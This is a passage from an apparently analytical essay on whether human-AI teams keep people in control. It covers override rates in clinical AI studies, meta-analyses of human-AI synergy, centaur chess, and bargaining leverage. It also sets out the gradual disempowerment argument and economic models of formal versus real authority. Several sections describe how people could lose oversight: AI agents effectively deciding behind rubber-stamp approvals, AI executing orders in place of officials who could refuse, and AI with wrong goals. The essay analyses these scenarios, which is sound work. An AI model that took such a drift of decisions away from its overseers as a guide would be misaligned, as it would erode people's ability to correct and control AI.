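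The name fits these seven studies poorly, because the clinicians in the four failures were not relying on the AI too much. In the knee study, radiologists who started with the wrong answer and then saw the AI's right one kept their own 238 times and switched 46 times. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times. In the other three failures, clinicians also held on to a wrong answer far more often than they abandoned a right one.

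The radiologists corrected 66% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 42% for the endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions. But the radiologists also changed 20% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, while the endoscopists did so with about 5%. The endoscopists' rates are almost the same as those of the reviewer in the worked example. The endoscopists achieved synergy with an AI that was right 73% of the time, but would not have with one that was right more than about 88% of the time.

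So there is a trap, and people can fall into it without becoming less vigilant. As the AI gets more accurate, people have to become more selective about overriding it, and these clinicians were not selective enough. In two of the four failures, the knee scans and the inflammatory lesions, the AI's lead was only three or four points. But seven studies cannot show that the lead caused the failure, and five of them used a simulated AI.

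*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two ways of combining judgments across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In the first, a person answers, then sees the AI's answer and can change their own. In the second, the person and the AI answer independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. People who received advice rejected 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answer, while the tiebreakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers. The second method was still more accurate overall, because people who had already answered seldom changed their answer even when the AI was right, and the AI was right far more often than wrong.

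### What the larger body of experiments shows

For a broader test, researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis. Since one experiment measures accuracy and another the quality of an essay, they first have to convert the results to a common scale. The usual choice is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *k* × (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The factor *k*, slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overstate differences. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

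The most up-to-date meta-analysis comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents update it as new studies appear by searching for papers, screening the summaries, reading the full texts, extracting the numbers and recalculating the results. The agents started from 1,759 records and followed citations forwards and backwards until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 after screening and 420 after reading.

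To qualify, a paper had to describe an original experiment in which people worked with generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and report how well people did with and without the AI. It also had to be peer-reviewed and in English. By 26 October 2026, the 420 papers had supplied 1,955 effect sizes, each comparing two conditions on one measure.

People with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of the people without it. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the team did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight unusual experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

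These are averages over very different experiments, and some teams did have synergy. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI divided the work, for instance by taking separate sub-tasks. But experimenters may have divided the work mainly on tasks that suited collaboration anyway. Vaccaro and colleagues also compared many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance. They treat these results as ideas to test in controlled experiments.

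#### The stronger partner

The 2026 analysis follows an earlier one that the same team did by hand. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and most of the AI systems were not generative. The pattern was the same, with augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. The two analyses share hardly any studies, so the lack of synergy is unlikely to be limited to older kinds of AI.

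The 2024 analysis also found that teams did better than either partner alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast well, because the AI was right 73% of the time in both, and the experimenters used the same interface and recruited from the same pool of people. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, they were right 55% of the time alone, hardly better than guessing, and 69% with the AI.

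The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the override condition for each was a *c* at least 2.7 times *w*. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 photographs. With the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for judging the AI's answer.

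If this explanation is right, people need a higher ratio when an AI is better than they are at a task, and they are also less able to reach that ratio.

The type of task mattered too. The 2024 analysis found a loss when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the result was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit teams because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But in over 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave input on the whole problem and the person then made the final decision.

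#### When both make the same mistakes

Even a strong partner is little help if it makes the same mistakes as its teammate. If two doctors learned the same error from a textbook, asking both of them will not reveal it.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this problem mathematically, based on the AI's ability and how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. In the model, a perfectly rational person never does worse for having the AI's answer, because they give it exactly the weight it deserves. The team then does strictly better than either member alone, unless the AI's evidence already includes everything the person knows. Real people may count the same evidence twice, or trust the AI too much or too little. When they do, the model has three regions, in which the best performer is the team, the person alone, or the AI alone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI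 model from 2024, fell in the region where the AI alone is best. Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model, was on the border between that region and the one where the team is best.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of doing better with an AI than without it. If the person knows exactly how reliable the AI is, any new information in its answers helps. People rarely know this, especially when the model is new or the question is unlike earlier ones. Byun and Wilder show that a person who doesn't know how reliable the AI is can still be sure of an improvement if its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to the person's own. If the errors run in the same direction, improvement is guaranteed only if the AI is accurate enough, and the person's judgment poor enough, to make up for the shared errors. In that case, using the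 AI is closer to handing over the task than to combining two sources of knowledge.

Byun and Wilder compared the errors that people and language models made on real forecasting questions and social science studies, and found that both erred in the same direction. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

One remedy is to let the AI answer the questions it is sure of and pass the rest to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 76 of them wrong, so a person should have been most useful here. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. When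 people saw the AI's answers directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The clinicians in the seven studies had mostly made the opposite mistake and kept their own wrong answers, but both groups had trouble telling when the AI was right.

### Teams that beat both members

One of the better examples of synergy comes from a business task. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play a classroom game in which they managed a shop's stock of one product, choosing how much to order each round. Players lost sales if they ordered too little and paid to store the surplus if they ordered too much. Deliveries could take several rounds or, in one version, never arrive.

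Each player tried three arrangements on three different products. In the first, a standard stock formula recommended an order and the player decided what to order. In the second, a language model saw the formula's recommendation, then made and explained its own, and the player decided. In the third, the language model placed the orders and the player could give it general advice every four rounds. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula alone, and the language model with the formula, without a player.

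They scored profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and never had anything left over:

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model with formula | 0.482 |
| Player with formula | 0.466 |
| Player with formula and language model | 0.534 |
| Language model with formula, player advising | 0.464 |

Players who saw the language model's recommendation and made the final decision earned about 10% more than whichever did better with the formula, the player or the model. Players contributed most when something unusual happened. When orders got lost, the formula kept counting them as stock on its way, and the model sometimes followed the formula. Players noticed and ordered more. They also cut their orders for a blazer in summer and raised them towards autumn. The model could reason about such things too, but not always at the same moments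 as the players, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

The gain depended on the player's role. The successful players approved or changed every order. When players only gave advice every few rounds, a role close to what Feng and colleagues call a consultant, the team scored no better than the language model alone. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving advice could change this result. Still, it is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep the benefits of a joint team without reviewing each decision.

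One reservation about the 10% is that the "person alone" also had the formula's recommendation. The experiment therefore shows what players and a language model add to each other when both already have a formula.

The second is that the average score can rise even if nobody does better than they could have done by either working alone or copying the AI. Suppose an AI scores 50, one player alone scores 40 and another scores 60. The players' average is 50, the same as the AI's score. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 50 and 60, and their average rises to 55. That is higher than both the AI's score and the players' original average, but each player has only matched the better of their own solo score and the AI's.

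Baek and colleagues tested for this synergy in individual players. They could not observe the same player on the same product both with and without the language model, so they compared the spread of scores in the two groups. They calculated that at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the product, must have done better than both the AI and their own unaided play. But the average individual gain was clearly above zero for only one of the three products, and it was slightly below zero for another. Some players lost by working with the AI, and on at least one product their losses may have cancelled out the gains.

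The players and the language model were also close in ability, which fits the pattern in the meta-analyses. The question-answering teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) are a more surprising case, because the people were much weaker than the AI. The people alone got slightly more than a third of the questions right, and the AI systems averaged a little over half. Together, the teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three-quarters if they had always chosen the best AI on the team.

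These people had answers from two AI systems, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both. They contributed mainly by choosing which answer to accept, and they could do this well without being able to answer most of the questions themselves. People may therefore remain useful for choosing between AI systems even after AI surpasses them at the task. This will work only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, and software might also learn to choose between the systems.

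### What the experiments leave out

There is much less evidence on synergy than on augmentation, with 54 experiments compared with 451 in the 2026 meta-analysis. Researchers who test the AI alone may also choose tasks it can complete alone, where a person is least likely to be needed. The 2024 analysis required separate scores for the person and the AI, so it excluded work that neither could do without the other. Both analyses may therefore understate how often teams are worth having.

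The age of the AI systems probably has the opposite effect. Peer review takes time, so a search that ended in October 2026 mainly covers models that developers have since replaced. On tasks where newer models are more accurate, to improve on the AI alone people need a higher ratio of corrections to spoiled answers than the people in these experiments did. But newer models also take on longer work, and few of these experiments resemble an engineer directing four agents for a day. A person can redirect such work early, which may help more than correcting an answer at the end. METR found that models did worse on work that called for judgment, so people might still add something there.

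AI agents carried out this meta-analysis, which raises the question of how far to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each of the three main steps, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent, built on a model from a different company, then checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to screen out and 83% of the decisions made after reading the full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. These samples are small for a search of more than 15,000 records, and different models can make similar errors. The best reason to trust the result is that the 2024 analysis, which people did themselves, reached the same conclusion from different studies.

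The most important gap for the argument about control is that nearly all these tasks have an agreed measure of success. The bird belongs to one species, the patient has one diagnosis, and more profit is better than less. Experimenters need such a measure to say who did best, but it can't capture what a person does when they set a team's goal. When the engineer decides that customers should have their money in two days even if a few more fraudulent claims get through, no answer key can show whether the AI would have chosen better, because the shop has to decide how much each result is worth.

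## Whether being needed gives people influence

Someone at the shop has to decide how much a faster refund is worth, and who gets a say depends partly on whom the shop can't do without. If only the engineer can keep the refund agents running safely, the owner has to listen when the engineer threatens to resign over a reckless change. The second premise of the hopeful argument is that the same reasoning applies to society, so if institutions go on needing people, people will keep influence over what those institutions do with AI.

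The engineer has leverage because the rest of the team would lose something if he or she withdrew. Being needed gives people little leverage if they cannot withdraw. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers, who had almost no say because they could not leave or safely refuse to work. People also have little leverage if they can easily be replaced, and the shop may need an engineer without needing this particular one.

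### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people's bargaining power, at work and in politics, depends on what kind of AI developers build. People stay indispensable and keep that power when AI augments them, letting them do things they could not do before, but they lose it when AI replaces them by copying what they already do. A government could still share out the wealth of an automated economy, but the recipients would have little power to object if someone later cut their share to almost nothing.

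His explanation is that nobody knows everything it takes to run even a medium-sized business, so owners have had to rely on what many different employees know. Owners can't take that knowledge away from employees as they could take back a machine. People who control an asset that a firm can't do without tend to earn more and have a say in its decisions. Once a firm has put its employees' knowledge into software, it can own and copy that knowledge. One of the shop's four agents keeps the documentation up to date, so the engineer who explains the system to it may gradually be giving up leverage.

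Augmentation alone does not protect people, because their leverage depends on how much worse the AI would do without them. In the diagnosis trial, physicians did much better with a language model's help, but the model did even better on its own.

Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth. He imagines someone automating every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, from herding sheep to weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours, because most of the value created since then came from new goods and services. That is a good reason to want AI that does new things, but it doesn't show that people will do the new jobs, since AI may learn those quickly too.

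### Dividing what a team earns

A simple bargain shows how a person can lose leverage while the team is still doing well. Suppose a person and an AI system earn 100 together. Alone, the person could earn 10 and the AI 40, so working together adds 50. If they split that gain equally, each gets 25 more than it could have earned alone.

In general, let *T* be what the team earns, *H* what the person could earn alone, and *A* what the AI could earn alone. The person's share is

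*H* + (*T* − *H* − *A*)/2

| AI alone | Gain from working together | Person's share | Other side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 80 | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

The person is equally skilled in all three rows, and the team always earns 100, but the person's share falls by 1 for every 2 that the AI's solo earnings rise. In the last row, the team earns only 10 more than the AI would alone. The person could have earned that 10 elsewhere, so the other side would lose nothing if the person left.

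The person gets the same amount if the team's earnings rise by as much as the AI's solo earnings. If the AI's solo earnings rise from 40 to 80 and the team's rise from 100 to 140, the person still gets 35. There is little reason to count on this, since the average team in the meta-analyses did worse than the better of its two members.

People usually bargain with the AI's owner rather than with the AI, which has no living expenses and doesn't refuse work over a low offer. If a shop rents the AI from an AI company, they bargain with both businesses, which have to divide the 65, 85 or 90 between themselves. An engineer who owned the agents outright would keep the whole 100 and become more independent each time the agents improved. People's influence may therefore depend as much on who owns AI as on how well they work with it.

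Competition between people can also lower an engineer's share. If another engineer would do the same job for 12, the owner can get 88 without this engineer, whose share falls to 11 even when the AI alone could earn only 40. If all the engineers jointly refuse to work, the owner's alternative is again the 40 that the AI could earn alone. A union or a licensed profession can therefore have leverage that none of its members has alone.

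Real bargains are seldom this simple, and a side that can wait usually gets more than half the gain. People can also trade money for a say in decisions. The engineer who could get 35 might accept 25 and the right to veto changes to the customer database, but if the engineer could get only 10, there would be nothing left to trade.

### Human-computer chess teams

Chess players have tested human-computer teams for longer than almost anyone else. After the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he proposed a form of chess in which people and computers cooperate. In June 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had a chess program to consult and an hour per game. Kasparov hoped the computers would prevent blunders and leave the players free to think about strategy. The match ended 3–3.

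In 2005, an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any mixture of players and computers. Grandmasters took part, but two American amateurs running several computers won. Their skill in using the programs apparently counted for more than skill at chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein, neuroscientists at the Hebrew University, say the freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 did better than either the best people or the best machines alone. This synergy came at least eight years after a computer had beaten the world champion.

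According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, people who played chess with computers usually helped by deciding which program to trust when the programs disagreed, and seldom by finding better moves themselves. The people who chose well between AI systems' answers to quiz questions were doing much the same job, which a program now does in chess.

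#### When people stopped adding strength

There is no exact date when human-computer chess teams lost their advantage over computers alone. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little advantage left. Kasparov was still confident in 2017 that a team with a good operator could beat the top machines. That year a program called Zor won a large freestyle tournament, and the best human-computer team came third. A single tournament is weak evidence, but the programs kept improving.

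*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) dates one large step to September 2020, when the free program Stockfish 12 began using a neural network to judge positions. Programs were already far stronger than people, but players still sometimes doubted their judgment in blocked positions that called for long-term planning. Stockfish 12 gained about 130 points over the previous version on the Elo scale, which converts a rating lead *d* into an expected share of the points:

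1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 130 gives about 68%.

The longest record comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days or weeks for each move and can generally use any program they like. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes how decisive the game used to be, with Hans Berliner winning the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. About 95% of games between top-rated players are now draws, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, by the statistician Mark Glickman (2025). He analysed 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between closely matched players and found that draws became steadily more common as ratings rose, until the rate levelled off near the top. He names the use of strong programs as a primary cause.

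For comparison, *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives draw rates of up to 65–75% among elite players without computers and 95% among the top programs alone. People with programs therefore draw about as often as programs do without people. When 55 games of the 33rd correspondence world championship final had ended in draws, one player wrote in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) that he would not be surprised if the only win came from someone miscopying the computer's move.

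People may still add something despite these draws. Chess probably ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so a team could understand the game better than its program and still have no way to show it. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd championship, told American Chess Magazine (2023) that he looked for openings with fixed pawn structures and room for long manoeuvres, even where the program rated the position as exactly equal. He also warned players against choosing a favourite opening that the program considers inferior, so part of the skill is knowing when not to overrule the program. Martin Fischer, in *A 30 month tournament*, takes the continuing success of certain players as proof that they do more than copy the program's moves.

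People may well still add something to a team with a chess program, but this gives them hardly any leverage, because the program's owner could nearly always get a draw against a strong opponent without them. The rules still let the person choose every move, so people kept their formal authority in chess for years after they stopped being needed.

#### How other work differs

Other work differs from chess in ways that should keep people useful for longer. Chess players agree on the goal, both sides see the whole board, and the rules stay the same. A program can play millions of practice games and learn the result of each one immediately. At the shop, people disagree about how much fraud to tolerate, customers hide things, tax rules change, and it may take months to discover that the fraud check has been rejecting honest people. A chess program can also do the whole job, while the refund agents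 may still need a person to call the bank.

Although conditions in chess favoured automation, people still improved the best human-computer teams for at least a decade after Deep Blue's victory. Programs may improve at a different pace in other trades, so people there may not remain useful for that long.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry about leverage from single teams to whole societies. Many accounts of people losing control of AI describe a sudden takeover by a system that wants power. Theirs does not need one. It has four main steps:

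1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and buying, and partly because they rely on people's work and thinking.
2. AI will do more and more of that work and thinking, so these systems will rely on people less.
3. Firms and states that keep people involved will lose ground to those that do not.
4. Losses of influence in one area will spread to others, for example when the owners of automated firms use their money to change the law, until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them.

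David Duvenaud told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues, including Duvenaud, use rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil, to show what a government can be like when it does not need its citizens. A ruler who can pay for an army without taxing anyone has less reason to ask what people want.

Joint teams do not necessarily prevent this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI agents working alone. If people in those teams let the AI shape the values their work expresses, and the teams still beat people working without AI, the economy could move away from what people value even though every team includes a person.

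#### Whether institutions served people because they needed them

Duvenaud argues that competition between countries spread democracy because those that schooled their people and let them take part in politics became more productive and had stronger armies. The timing fits, since liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution. But the Soviet Union needed workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did, and it gave them very little say in government.

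People can also have influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet political parties compete hard for their votes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one.

Defenders of the argument have a fair answer to both examples. Pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway still taxes wages, and most of its economy still depends on people's work. Kulveit and colleagues also claim only that institutions serve people partly because they need them, which is much easier to defend than Duvenaud's history of democracy. Nobody has yet seen a rich country that needs almost nobody's work, so it is hard to judge from history how strong this step is.

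#### Whether AI removes the need

The objection from comparative advantage, which Amodei relies on for the near future, is that people will have something useful to do even if AI is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 small programs or answer 20 letters, while a person can write one program or answer two letters. In the time it takes to answer one letter, the AI could write five programs, but the person could write only half of one. If people want both programs and letters, the person should answer letters.

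Comparative advantage gives the person a job but does not determine the wage. The person takes an hour to answer two letters that the AI could answer in six minutes. If AI is scarce and costs £1,000 an hour, those six minutes cost £100, and the person can ask for almost that much. If AI costs £10 an hour, nobody will pay more than £1 for the person's hour, and the AI's owner loses only £1 if the person stops. Comparative advantage therefore protects people's leverage only while AI is scarce. AI might stay scarce for a long time if firms keep finding new uses for it, but those firms would then also be bidding for the electricity and land that people need.

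The objection from bottlenecks is stronger. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI may be unable to do some of them. Brynjolfsson points out that a program good at reading mammograms cannot do a radiologist's 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In work published in 2018, he and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That was before AI agents, but *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) reports that software written by AI is still uneven in quality and depends heavily on people to judge, check and maintain it.

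People can gain leverage as AI improves if they do a task that the AI still can't. Suppose AI raises a team's earnings from 100 to 1,000 but can sell nothing until the person has done the last task. The person's share rises to 505. When the AI learns to do that task well enough to earn 980 alone, the person's share drops to 15. Automating the task earns the AI's owner another 490, so developers have a strong reason to work on it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path for wages, which could rise before they collapse.

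Influence also depends on how many people can do the last task. An identity check will pay very little because anyone can pass it, but a task that takes years to learn may pay a few experts very well. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* warns that firms are cutting the junior jobs in which people become experts, which could leave fewer experts, each with more leverage.

A third reply is that many customers will still want a human teacher, nurse or musician. Chess supports this, since programs have been far better than people for many years and audiences still watch people play each other under rules that ban computer help. Players can make a decent living this way, but it gives them power mainly over those who want to watch them. A grandmaster who refuses to play can hurt a tournament but not the makers of chess programs.

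Nurses would probably have more influence than grandmasters, since a strike would hurt any government whose voters wanted human nurses. But their pay would still depend on customers or taxpayers having money from somewhere else, and tastes can change. Kulveit has argued that culture largely determines what consumers want. If AI produces most of the stories, songs and advice people take in, it may affect how much they care whether a nurse is human.

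#### Whether competition removes people

The effect of competition depends on how much a firm's growth slows when it keeps people in its decisions. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one with people grows 8% a year while the other grows 10%. After 20 years, the firm with people has 41% of their combined business, which its owners might accept. If it grows 10% a year and the other grows 20%, its share drops to 15%. The gap in growth rates may also widen as AI improves, so firms that can keep people and stay competitive at first may later be unable to.

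*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes with the most detailed criticism of the argument, makes an objection that still holds given these numbers. An owner can let AI run a firm without supervision and still own the profits. The notes find no competitive reason for AI systems to own capital themselves, so people as a group could stop working without becoming poor. Among the four parts of control, competition would push people out of planning and approval, but much less out of setting the goal.

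The objection is right about the cost of ownership, but an owner who sets a goal also has to make sure the firm follows it. An owner who wants only the highest profit can leave the AI unsupervised, while one who also wants honest advertising and safe products has to check for them, which takes time that a less careful rival will save. The objection is strongest if AI reliably does what its owner intends without supervision, which no one can yet promise.

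A national law requiring every firm to keep people in certain decisions would stop firms within the country from undercutting each other, but foreign firms could still undercut them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is fairly optimistic about agreements, since few countries and companies lead in AI and their leaders would not want to lose power. But it also includes a story in which agreements fail, with about 20 leading developers, several rival blocs, and no country willing to let another inspect its AI.

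#### Who would lose influence

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that if AI does what people intend, and owners keep their wealth and officials keep their offices, the result looks more like power concentrated in a few people than like everyone losing power. By its rough guess, a future where even the powerful lose control of such AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The distinction matters to the chief executive of an AI company, but someone with no savings and a share of 10 is in much the same position either way.

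Kulveit replied that owners and officials may be less secure than they look, because property has value only while the state enforces it, and people can hold power in name without using it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors have collected money for the Crown since about the 13th century. The king at first had a real say in how to spend it, but now has almost none. Other readers objected that kings did not lose power slowly and quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. That is a good objection to the word "gradual", but it is less comforting about the outcome, because the kings saw what was happening and still lost.

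For most people, the vote is a more realistic source of influence than capital. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents a legal identity through companies with human owners, responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. People don't have to be useful to an employer to vote, so this is the best answer to the view that only leverage at work counts as influence.

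One weakness of relying on the vote is that winners do not always keep their promises to losers. Brynjolfsson gives the example of free trade, which economists recommended on the understanding that those who gained would compensate those who lost. He says the winners dropped their promise of compensation as they grew more powerful. Voters could punish them for it, but the losers still were not compensated.

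The other weakness is that governments need people to enforce the law. A president who ignores an election still needs soldiers and officials to obey, and they can refuse. If AI does their jobs and follows whoever holds office, that refusal is no longer possible. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a slower way for people to lose influence. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a delay and hand more decisions to AI, until people no longer have the expertise to challenge those decisions. Citizens still vote and officials keep their titles, but they no longer make the real decisions.

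#### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that the whole account leaves out society's ability to resist. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise, and push governments to change course. Major conflict could even begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people would act in anticipation of its arrival.

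Jedlička is surely right that the process would not be smooth. This weakens any confident forecast of decline, but leaves open who would win the conflicts. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way of regaining the influence they lost. By that definition, a country that automates most of its economy but can still vote to reverse the change has not been permanently disempowered.

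How well people can resist depends on when they start. Workers who strike while the owner's alternative is 40 can stop most of what the team earns. When the alternative is 90, the owner can wait them out. People could use their current leverage to get something more lasting, such as a legal right to approve certain decisions, shares in the firms that own AI, or limits on automating the army and the courts. An engineer who wins a veto over changes to the customer database while the shop still depends on their work may keep it long after that, but the veto will be useful only if the engineer reads each change before approving it.

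## Formal authority and effective authority in a team

An engineer who approves every database change without reading it still has a veto, but the agents decide what happens to the database. The third premise of the hopeful argument, that people who have the right to decide actually do so, fails in cases like this. Firms had this problem long before AI, and economists have a simple model of it.

### Aghion and Tirole's model

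Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) points out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. The shareholders keep their formal authority, but effective authority, which Aghion and Tirole call "real authority", may lie several levels below them.

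In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and some projects are so harmful that neither would pick one at random. Both then investigate. The superior learns the value of every project with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does the same with probability *e*. A superior who knows the values picks her own favourite. A superior who doesn't know them accepts the subordinate's proposal, because it will probably be of some use to her and a blind choice could be a disaster. If neither knows the values, they carry out no project.

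The subordinate therefore decides, in effect, with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the engineer is the superior and a refund agent is the subordinate. In the first row below, the engineer knows the system well and the agent is mediocre. In the second, the agent has improved and the engineer has little time to investigate:

| *E* | *e* | Engineer decides | Agent in effect decides | Nothing happens |
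|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 10% | about 86% | about 4% |

In both rows, the engineer has the same right to refuse any change. Anyone who checked the shop's rules, or its record of who signed what, would see no difference.

The engineer may even prefer the second row. Let the engineer's own favourite be worth *B*, and the agent's favourite be worth a share *α* of that on average. Before counting the cost of investigating, the engineer can expect

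*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

If *α* is 0.9, this rises from 0.78*B* in the first row to 0.87*B* in the second. If *α* is 0.5, it falls from 0.70*B* to 0.53*B*. The two rows are equally good when *α* is about 0.76, so the engineer benefits from losing most of the decisions only when the agent's choices are close to the engineer's own.

The model also explains why *E* tends to fall. An engineer who investigates successfully gets *B*, but one who doesn't can still expect *αeB* from the agent's proposal, so knowing is worth only the difference:

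(1 − *αe*)*B*

With *α* at 0.9, the engineer's gain from looking drops from 0.55*B* to about 0.15*B* as the agent's *e* rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Because that is about a quarter of the original gain, even a diligent engineer might stop looking.

Supervising more subordinates has a similar effect, since attention to one takes time from the others. Aghion and Tirole argue that a firm can gain from overloading its managers, because overloaded managers interfere less, and human subordinates have more reason to search for good projects when they don't expect to be overruled. An AI agent probably doesn't need this encouragement, so a shop that leaves its agents alone saves the engineer's time but is unlikely to make the agents try harder.

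A superior who knows less than her subordinate can sometimes use her veto to get information. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the plausible projects would cost her money, she can refuse every project until the subordinate gives her information that rules that one out. The engineer could likewise refuse any change to the payments code until the agent demonstrates that the change cannot cause a customer to be paid twice. This works only if the engineer knows what to be afraid of and can check the demonstration.

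### When a better AI gives people less reason to try

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a firm with an employee and an AI system. The AI looks for the project that is best for the firm, and finds it with some probability. The employee has to make an effort to learn anything, and would rather carry out a project that suits them. The firm chooses which of the two has the final say.

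Athey and colleagues show that an employee makes less effort as the AI improves, whoever has the final say. They describe the danger as people falling "asleep at the wheel". An employee without the final say does work that matters only when the AI finds nothing, while one who has it can still fall back on the AI's choice.

In a simple case, the cost of effort rises with its square, and the employee gets 1 from their own favourite project and 0.8 from the AI's. Keeping the letters from Aghion and Tirole's model, with *E* for the person and *e* for the AI, the employee's best choice is *E* = 1 − 0.8*e* with the right to decide and *E* = 1 − *e* without it:

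| AI's chance of finding the best project | Employee's chance of being informed, with the right to decide | How often the AI in effect decides | Employee's chance of being informed, without the right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 65% | 0.10 |

Having the right to decide makes the employee more careful, but they still let the AI decide in about two-thirds of cases once it is good enough.

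A firm can lose money by installing a better AI. Suppose the AI has the final say, the best project is worth 1 to the firm, and the employee's favourite is worth 0.80. With no AI, the employee makes a full effort and the firm gets 0.80. With an AI that finds the best project half the time, the employee makes half the effort and the firm gets 0.70. The AI has to find the best project 75% of the time for the firm to get 0.80 again.

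For this reason, Athey and colleagues think a firm might choose an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or an "antagonistic" AI that tends to recommend projects the employee dislikes. At the online shop, that could be an agent whose default plan always puts the engineer on call at the weekend, which gives the engineer a reason to come up with another plan.

Their paper has no data on how much effort people actually make. It also leaves out some motives, such as fear of blame or pride in the work, that could keep an engineer reading even when the agents are nearly always right. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), Athey concludes that organisations have to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job.

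### How authority moves in the refunds team

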